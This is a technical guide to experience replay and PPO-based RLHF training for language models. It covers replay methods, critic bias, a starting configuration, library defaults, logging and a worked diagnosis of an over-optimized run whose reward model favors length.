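The optimum at 50 percent is uncertain because of noise. ExGRPO weights pass rates with a bell curve centered on 0.5. With the default standard deviation of 1, a pass rate of 1 in 8 gets 93 percent as much weight as a pass rate of 0.5. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 increases that only to 97 percent, yet accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Such a small change in sampling is unlikely to explain that drop, so differences of about two points may be mostly chance.

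Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed without replay but stayed stable in a separate run with ExGRPO. Without replay, the model solved so few mathematics problems that it received little useful signal, and its entropy rose sharply. Zhan and colleagues attribute the stability to replaying the few lucky successes, which kept giving the policy something to learn from. Average mathematics accuracy was 3.7 percent before training, 3.4 percent after training without replay and 6.1 percent with replay.

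On three broader benchmarks, the same model's average rose from 1.3 to 30.8 percent. Much of this gain came from a multiple-choice science test, where its score rose from 0.2 to 59 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the original model was probably not giving answers in a form the checker could read. The run is good evidence that replay can prevent a collapse caused by rare rewards, but weaker evidence that it teaches reasoning.

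Park and Chang also tested ExGRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. ExGRPO averaged 31.4 percent accuracy, below ordinary GRPO's 33.6 percent, but it solved 59 percent of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with GRPO's 55 percent.

### Savings in generation and in total compute

Replayed responses do not have to be generated again, but the program still has to train on them. If replay adds them to the batch without replacing any new responses, each update takes longer, so the run gets shorter only if the policy needs few enough updates to make up for the extra time.

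In Yoo and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, replay lengthened the training stage from 40 to 93 seconds and the whole update from 194 to 241 seconds. With replay, the policy reached the baseline's final average accuracy on contest problems after 151 updates instead of 200. Because each update took longer, the total time fell by only 6 percent by these figures, from 10.8 hours to 10.1.

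At equal training compute, excluding generation, average accuracy was 0.75 points higher with replay, even though the replay policy had seen only 86 percent as many training prompts. This suggests that a policy can still learn from a response after one update on it.

ExGRPO saves very little generation, since each update needs 960 new responses instead of the 1,024 in an ordinary update in its setup. The time per update on the 7-billion-parameter model rose by 19 percent. ExGRPO's main purpose is to learn more from selected prompts.

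RLEP matched its baseline's best AIME 2024 score after 135 updates, while the baseline needed 380. An ordinary update takes about 160 seconds and replay adds 5, so RLEP reached that score in roughly 6 hours instead of 17. But the stored answers came from a 400-update run that took about 18 hours, and the trained policy then generated 64 more answers to every question. The method therefore saves time only if several later runs can reuse the same answers.

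Replaying stored responses saves time more easily when generating new ones involves slow outside tools. In Park and Chang's search tasks, an update with 128 new groups and up to 64 replayed ones took 166 seconds. An update with 192 new groups took 197 seconds and led to lower accuracy.

### Repetition, drift and narrowing

Training repeatedly on the same responses can make the policy memorize them. Pan's runs with a repeated batch are a severe example. Replay methods spread the repetition over more responses. In Park and Chang's mathematics run, most stored groups were never replayed, and those with high initial headroom were replayed about twice on average. Headroom also falls as the policy learns a response, which lowers that response's priority. Still, a small set of groups supplied most of the replayed data, so it's worth counting how often each group is replayed.

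Limiting the age or drift of stored responses addresses the second danger. In single runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Yoo and colleagues found an average accuracy of 16.6 percent with an age limit of 10 updates, 15.3 percent with a limit of 60, and 15.8 percent without replay. Even with the longer limit, clipping applied to less than 1 percent of replayed tokens, so a low clip fraction does not show that old data is harmless.

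Park and Chang measure drift directly, as the average squared change in the log probabilities of a group's tokens. Their limit of 0.001 for mathematics corresponds to a typical change of about 3 percent in a token's probability. A group's age only roughly predicted its drift, because some groups exceeded the limit after a single update.

The drift limit did not prevent entropy collapse. After the training score reached 0.40, entropy fell below 0.03 in 237 steps with replay, 207 with 384 new groups, and 318 with 256 new groups and no replay. Replay therefore delayed the fall only relative to the 384-group run, which took as many gradient steps per update. Near the collapse, the policy was changing so fast that few stored groups still passed the drift check.

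Another objection is that replaying successes strengthens what the policy can already do. Yoo and colleagues reply that their rule favors rare successes. Before training, 99 percent of the highest-priority groups for the 4-billion-parameter model contained mostly wrong answers. Their trained policy also solved more problems at least once in repeated attempts, 48.9 percent compared with 42.0 percent. In RLEP, Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from replaying failed answers along with successful ones.

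Zhan and colleagues also found that some correct answers in the buffer had faulty reasoning, such as mathematics solutions with invalid blocks of code, and that replaying them made such reasoning more common. They therefore replay the response with the lowest entropy under the current policy, which tends to have sounder reasoning. For most models, they also wait until the policy solves 35 percent of a batch before starting replay.

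ExGRPO stops replaying prompts that the policy solves on every attempt, which could lead to forgetting. But bringing back a tenth of them every 25 steps lowered accuracy from 48.4 to 45.3 percent. Shen, Milani and colleagues, in contrast, found that rehearsal helped. The results probably differ because their method favors prompts on which the policy has recently performed poorly.

### Replay with a reward model and a critic

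Few published tests cover replay with a learned reward model, and even fewer also include a critic. Zhan and colleagues tested ExGRPO with a reward model, training Qwen2.5 7B on 7,000 chat prompts. They replaced the pass rate with the spread of rewards within each group. The average score over three chat and instruction benchmarks rose from 20.0 to 21.7 percent. The test was small, and it did not include a critic because GRPO doesn't use one.

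Zhang and colleagues mention a method by Dou and colleagues that uses PPO's critic to find promising partial responses from early training, then revisits them. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critics designed to learn from old data as standard in classical reinforcement learning but unexplored for language models.

A stored critic prediction becomes wrong when the policy improves. Suppose a response scored 0.6 when the critic expected 0.2, giving an advantage of +0.4. If the policy now averages 0.9 on that prompt, the advantage should be −0.3. Replaying the response with the stored prediction would reinforce it even though it is now worse than average.

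This reversal can't happen in GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, because a correct response never scores below its group's average. A stale advantage there has the wrong size but not the wrong sign. With graded scores from a reward model, the sign can reverse even without a critic.

PPO has an advantage over GRPO when replaying stored responses because it can get new predictions by running the current critic over the stored text, without generating a new group. But training on old rewards can still bias the critic. If a third of the batch comes from an older policy with an average reward of 0.6 and the rest comes from the current policy, which averages 0.9, the critic learns to predict 0.8. New responses then score 0.1 above the critic's prediction on average.

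Clipping the critic's loss can add to this error. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO that computes the squared error of the critic's prediction both before and after clipping the prediction to a range around the stored value, then uses the larger error as the loss. With a stored value of 0.2 and a clip range of 0.2, a current prediction of 0.9 is clipped to 0.4. If the target is below 0.65, the unclipped error is larger and its gradient lowers the prediction. If the target is above 0.65, the clipped error is larger and its gradient is zero, so replayed tokens cannot raise the prediction even when the target is higher than 0.9.

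A cautious first test of replay in PPO with a reward model would be to recompute the critic's predictions and the KL penalties for stored responses before each update, and to train the critic only on new responses.

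## Setting up a run and diagnosing one that fails

No published experiment tests all of these choices together on a chat model, so an engineer has to start with cautious settings and use the logs to decide what to change. The example here is a 7-billion-parameter chat model that has finished supervised fine-tuning, with a reward model of the same size and 50,000 varied prompts.

### A starting configuration

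In the last column, "preference" means experience with reward models trained on human preferences, and "verifiable" means a finding carried over from tasks with checkable answers.

| Setting | Value | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per update | 512, one per prompt | common in RLHF; one response per prompt gives the critic more variety | preference; verifiable for the variety |
| Gradient steps per update | 2 (two minibatches, one epoch) | Mistral saw losses only with more than two minibatches | verifiable |
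| Age of responses | generation waits for each update | removes one possible cause of failure | both |
| Filtering and replay | none | gains are small or uncertain | both |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001, constant | low end of the usual range | common practice |
| Critic learning rate | 0.00001 | ten times the policy's, as in stable PPO runs | verifiable |
| KL weight $\beta$ | 0.05, in the reward | kept long chat runs stable | preference |
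| Clip range | 0.2 | used by InstructGPT | preference |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 1 and 1 | limits the harm from a biased critic | verifiable |
| Scores | mean 0, standard deviation 1, capped at ±5 | limits outliers | preference |
| Advantages | normalized over all 512 responses | small groups made training unstable | preference |
| Score without an end token | −2 | below nearly all finished responses | calculation |
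| Length limit | 1,024 tokens | room for long chat answers | judgment |
| Temperature | 1.0 | no temperature correction to forget | judgment |
| Critic at the start | copy of the reward model, trained alone for 40 steps | its early predictions are biased | both |

With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1, the critic's errors add noise but don't consistently push the policy the wrong way, because each prediction depends only on earlier text. If $\lambda$ were 0.95 instead, the final score would have a direct weight of only about 0.0000002 in the advantage estimate for the first of 300 tokens.

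The effect of a KL weight depends on the spread of the reward scores. Scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9 on validation data. Dividing scores by 1.9 while keeping $\beta$ at 0.05 makes the penalty almost twice as strong relative to the score. If the policy barely changes, 0.025 is a reasonable second value for $\beta$.

The −2 penalty for unfinished responses also depends on the normalization. If scores are roughly normally distributed, 16 percent of finished responses score below −1, so a penalty of −1 would let the policy raise its score on those by never stopping. A penalty of −2 reduces that share to about 2 percent.

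These settings determine the size of the run.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the main run | 500 updates × 512 | 256,000 |
| Gradient steps | 500 updates × 2 | 1,000 |
| Extra responses for the critic | 20 batches × 512 | 10,240 |
| Uses of each prompt | 256,000 / 50,000 | about 5 |
| Updates before a prompt returns | 50,000 / 512 | about 98 |

InstructGPT also trained on 256,000 responses. The time per update depends on the hardware, but as an invented example, suppose that generation takes 60 seconds, scoring 15 and training 45. Generation then takes half of each 120-second update, and the run lasts 16.7 hours. Doubling the generation speed would save at most a quarter of that time. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists the time spent in each phase among the logged metrics, so a few updates are enough to replace these timings with measured ones. Generation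 probably takes a larger share of the time when responses are long, as in reasoning tasks.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that the weights of the policy, critic, reference model and reward model together take about 56 gigabytes if each model has 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision. Gradients and optimizer states need additional memory.

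### Defaults in three libraries

Few engineers write PPO from scratch. Three common libraries are TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. The table draws on Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page for TRL, verl's *Config Explanation* and longer parameter list (*训练配置参数与指标说明*), and the OpenRLHF 0.10.2 guides, including *Common CLI Options*.

| Setting | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 8 per GPU | 1,024 | 1,024 in the main example |
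| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 per epoch by its sizing rule |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 in the main example |
| Critic learning rate | same as the policy's | 0.00001 | 0.000009 in one example |
| Learning rate schedule | linear decay | constant | cosine decay to a tenth |
| KL penalty in the reward | 0.05 | off | 0.01 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clip range, policy / critic | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
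| Longest response | 53 tokens | 512 tokens | whatever the context allows |
| Training the critic first | no setting listed | `trainer.critic_warmup`, 0 | `--critic.freezing_steps` |

Several library defaults would spoil the example run without any warning. TRL's defaults come from the summarization task, so they would cut every chat answer at 53 tokens, and on eight GPUs each batch would hold only 64 responses. verl's defaults come from grade-school mathematics and include no reward model or KL penalty. Switching the penalty on would also require raising its weight, because the default is far below 0.05 (verl's main page lists 0.005 in one place and 0.001 in another). OpenRLHF's main example is also mathematical and uses a KL weight of 0.00001.

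The libraries also differ in how they penalize unfinished responses. TRL applies no penalty by default. Its `missing_eos_penalty` option subtracts a constant from the score, whereas Huang and colleagues replace the score. With a constant of 1, an unfinished response that scores 4 still gets 3. OpenRLHF's `--reward.stop_properly_penalty_coef` replaces the score with the coefficient if the coefficient is negative, and otherwise multiplies the score by it. Multiplying works for rewards between 0 and 1, but reward models can give negative scores. A coefficient of 0.5 would then raise a score of −2 to −1, which rewards the policy for not finishing.

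### Checks before the first long run

Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are silent ones, where training runs normally but the policy learns the wrong thing. Six short checks catch most of them.

1. Run one update with a single minibatch and a single epoch. Every ratio should be 1, apart from rounding, and the clip fraction should be 0. Check the variance as well as the mean, since ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 also average 1. Then run an update with two minibatches. The ratios should now differ from 1 on the second step, and the optimizer should have taken exactly two steps.

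2. Compare the probabilities from the generation software with those that the training software computes for the same tokens. Li, in *Rollout Correction*, warns that many programs wrongly assume the two are equal. In verl, the engineer has to turn on `calculate_log_probs` to see the difference.

3. Generate 200 responses and count how many contain an end token. Confirm that padding uses a different token, that the reward lands on the last real token, and that prompt and padding tokens don't enter the loss. The end token should enter it, because stopping is a choice that the policy has to learn.

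4. Run a few hundred human comparisons through the training program's own scoring code. The reward model should pick the preferred response as often as it did in its original evaluation. A lower rate often points to a chat template that differs between the policy and the reward model. Tiny differences are harmless: Huang and colleagues found that padding on the left instead of the right shifted their largest reward model's scores by only 0.0005 on average.

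5. Train the critic alone until its explained variance on unused responses is above zero and has stopped rising quickly. The policy is fixed during this stage, so the critic can train on the same responses more than once without their going out of date.

6. Replace the reward model with a simple rule, such as a higher reward for shorter answers, and run 20 updates. If the average reward doesn't rise, the fault lies in the program or the learning rate and not in the reward model.

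The second check needs a suitable measure. nano-verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling*, from a project derived from verl, treats an average importance weight below 0.5 or above 2 as a warning, along with a standard deviation above 1. The average is a poor alarm, though, because its expected value is 1 however much the two distributions differ, as long as generation can produce every token:

$$\sum_j q_j\,\frac{\pi_j}{q_j} = \sum_j \pi_j = 1,$$

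where $q_j$ and $\pi_j$ are the generation and training probabilities of token $j$. The standard deviation is more informative, but a limit of 1 is loose. If probabilities typically differ by 5 percent per token, the standard deviation is only about 0.05, yet full-sequence weights for 300-token responses would leave an effective sample size of 47 percent. Swift, another training library, can log the effective sample size without changing the training.

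Hugging Face also publishes a 1-billion-parameter summarization run that can be reproduced to test the whole system at once. In that run, GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the supervised model's. Reproducing the result requires generating a million responses.

### What to log

| Quantity | How to compute it | What its movement means |
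|---|---|---|
| Score | reward model's average, before the KL penalty | should rise, but can rise while answers get worse |
| Total reward | score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence | PPO's actual objective; a lasting fall means that optimization is failing |
| KL to the reference model | sum of $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over a response, averaged over responses | slow growth is normal; sudden growth means fast drift |
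| Entropy | $-\sum p\log p$ at each position, averaged over tokens | slow decline is normal; a plunge or a steady rise is a warning |
| Clip fraction | share of tokens that clipping affects, for each gradient step | growth means that each batch moves the policy further |
| Gradient norm | length of the gradient before any limit on it | a jump suggests outliers or unlikely text |
| Response length | tokens up to the end token, plus the share of responses that finish | steady growth suggests that the reward model favors length |
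| Critic error | explained variance, measured against actual returns | below 0 is worse than a constant guess |
| Independent quality | win rate against the supervised model, from a judge that training doesn't use | a fall while the score rises means over-optimization |

Hugging Face says the total reward should keep rising if training works, but a rising reward isn't enough to establish that it does, as the two over-optimized summarization runs showed.

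A metric's name can be misleading. TRL's `objective/entropy` sums negative log probabilities over the whole response, so it grows with length. A 200-token response at 0.50 per token gives 100, while a 300-token response at 0.35 per token gives 105, so the metric rises even though the policy has become less random. TRL's `policy/entropy_avg` doesn't have this problem. Total KL divergence also depends on length. At 0.02 nats per token, it is about 1 nat for a 53-token summary but 6 nats for a 300-token answer.

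The critic's loss is also hard to interpret on its own, since it grows whenever returns become more varied. TRL's list of PPO metrics includes this loss but not explained variance, which another library, RLinf, includes in its *Training Metrics*.

Lambert's illustrative ranges for a healthy run are a KL divergence that gradually reaches 2 to 5, with trouble above 10, and a clip fraction of 5 to 30 percent. The clip fraction range doesn't suit the example configuration, because clipping can't act on the first of its two gradient steps. The average clip fraction is therefore half the value on the second step, and a healthy run may well stay below 5 percent. The trend within a run is more useful than any fixed limit.

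To measure the win rate, the judge can compare pairs of answers to the same 500 prompts every 25 updates, with the answers in each pair shown in random order. This increases the number of responses generated over the run by 10,000, or 4 percent. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so a drop from 60 to 58 percent is too small to distinguish from noise.

The judge may also prefer longer answers. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate increased with summary length, and that whitening the rewards made little difference to the win rate among summaries of similar length. A second win rate for pairs of similar length is therefore worth recording.

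### From symptom to cause

The tests that take the least compute examine saved responses and need no training. The next least compute-intensive tests restart training from a checkpoint saved just before the problem began, so the example run should save one every 25 updates.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Cheapest test that separates them | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises, win rate falls | reward model overrates length or another pattern | compare answers of similar length; read the highest-scoring ones | return to the best checkpoint; correct the reward |
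| Score is flat from the start | program error, strong KL penalty or noisy gradient | use the simple reward; then try 20 updates with $\beta$ at 0 | fix the error, lower $\beta$ or enlarge the batch |
| Ratios differ from 1 on the first step | dropout, or old probabilities from other software | compute the same batch twice in the training software | if the results differ, turn off dropout; otherwise correct the old probabilities |
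| Clip fraction is 0 on later steps | policy compared with itself, or very small steps | check whether a token's probability changes after a step while its ratio stays at 1 | if so, fix the stored probabilities; otherwise the steps may just be small |
| KL and clip fraction climb quickly | outlying scores, or too much movement per batch | plot the scores; restart with half the learning rate | cap the scores, or take smaller or fewer steps |
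| Entropy nears zero | normal convergence, or collapse onto one pattern | compare eight answers to each of 20 prompts | if they are near-copies and the win rate has stalled, strengthen $\beta$ or vary the prompts |
| Entropy and gradient norm jump | rare tokens with large advantages, or old responses | check response ages and the tokens with the largest updates | lower the learning rate, or discard old responses |
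| Responses grow to the limit | reward favors length, or the policy can't stop | check for end tokens; plot score against length | add a length penalty, or fix the padding |
| Responses shrink early | biased critic, or whitened rewards | plot the critic's predictions by position | train the critic longer, or stop whitening rewards |
| Explained variance stays below 0 | critic lags behind the policy, or has wrong targets | freeze the policy for 20 updates | if it recovers, raise the critic's learning rate; if not, check rewards and masks |
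| Some seeds fail | settings near the limit of stability | repeat the failed seeds with half the learning rate | keep the lower rate if they succeed |

Changing one setting at a time matters most when two causes produce the same curve. KL can grow quickly because the learning rate is too high or because the reward model overrates some pattern, and lowering the learning rate slows the growth in both cases. Comparing win rates at the same KL before and after the change distinguishes the two causes. If the slower run has a higher win rate, the steps were too large. If its win rate is just as low, the reward is the more likely cause.

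### A failing run, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer wants to make more use of each batch, so they raise the number of epochs in the starting configuration to four, which gives eight gradient steps per update.

| Update | Score | KL | Total reward | Entropy per token | Clip fraction, last step | Length | Explained variance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
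| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 5% | 280 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 6% | 300 | 0.35 | 58% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 8% | 350 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 11% | 450 | 0.41 | 55% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 24 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 14% | 590 | 0.40 | 44% |

The total reward rises throughout, so the optimization works. The critic's explained variance is steady. After update 200, the win rate falls by 17 points, far more than chance would explain, while responses grow by 240 tokens. This pattern matches the first row of the symptom table, but the clip fraction also rises, so the extra steps may also have done damage.

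The engineer starts with saved responses. At update 400, the policy wins 58 percent of the 110 pairs in which the two answers have similar lengths, but only 40 percent of the other 390. The damage is therefore mostly in answers whose length has changed.

The next test, which took a few minutes of scoring, used human comparisons and showed that the reward model favors longer answers. The model scored the preferred answer higher 83 percent of the time when people preferred the longer of two answers, but only 41 percent of the time when they preferred the shorter.

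To test the extra steps, the engineer restarts training from update 200 with two steps per update. The policy now takes 210 updates to reach a KL divergence of 16, instead of the original run's 100, and its win rate there is 56 percent instead of 55. That difference is well within its standard error of about 3 points. The extra steps made the policy drift faster but didn't measurably change its win rate at a given KL divergence, which matches what Gao and colleagues found when they varied the KL penalty.

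The engineer therefore corrects the reward for length. Among pairs of supervised answers that the judge considers equally good, the score rises by 0.25 points for every 100 extra tokens, so the added 310 tokens account for about 0.8 of the 2.3 points gained, or about a third. In a new run, the engineer subtracts 0.25 points per 100 tokens. The run starts from the supervised model, because the policy at update 200 has already begun to write longer answers, and keeps the eight steps so that only the reward differs.

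If the win rate now keeps rising beyond a KL divergence of 9, the length bias was the main problem. If it peaks there again, the reward model has other errors, and the engineer needs new human comparisons of the policy's current answers. A length penalty could also shorten answers that need to be long, so some of the judge's prompts should call for detailed answers.

### Comparing two settings fairly

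To test whether 1,024 responses per update work better than 512, the engineer should train both settings on the same total number of responses. If that total is 256,000, the larger batch gets 250 updates and the smaller gets 500. If time matters more than data, the comparison should also include the hours each run took.

The learning rate has to suit each batch size. The square-root rule gives 0.0000014 as a starting point for the larger batch. Lambert warns that adjusting the learning rate can't fully compensate for a different batch size in PPO, because clipping ties the batch size to the effective size of each step. The PPO experiments that support the rule took one gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect. The example takes two steps per batch, so clipping can take effect, and each batch size should be tested at half the rate the rule gives, at that rate and at twice that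 rate.

The learning rate schedule can also distort the result. With linear decay to zero, a run stopped halfway is still at half its initial learning rate, while a run planned for that length has reached zero. Comparing points along a single curve is only fair if the learning rate is constant, which is one reason to use a constant rate in the example.

Huang and colleagues tried only one learning rate, so their results don't show whether another rate would have prevented the failures. Each setting also needs several seeds. A practical plan is to run one seed for each of the six combinations of batch size and learning rate, then run the best rate for each batch size with four new seeds. New seeds are needed because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

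That makes 14 runs, or about 230 hours at the invented speed. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, four seeds per setting are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Collapsed runs should stay in the results, with a count for each setting, because averaging only the runs that didn't collapse favors whichever setting collapses more often.

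Luck also affects which checkpoint looks best. Even if a policy's true quality never changed, the highest win rate from 20 independent evaluations on 500 prompts each would be about 4 percentage points above its true win rate. The engineer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and reporting its win rate on another.
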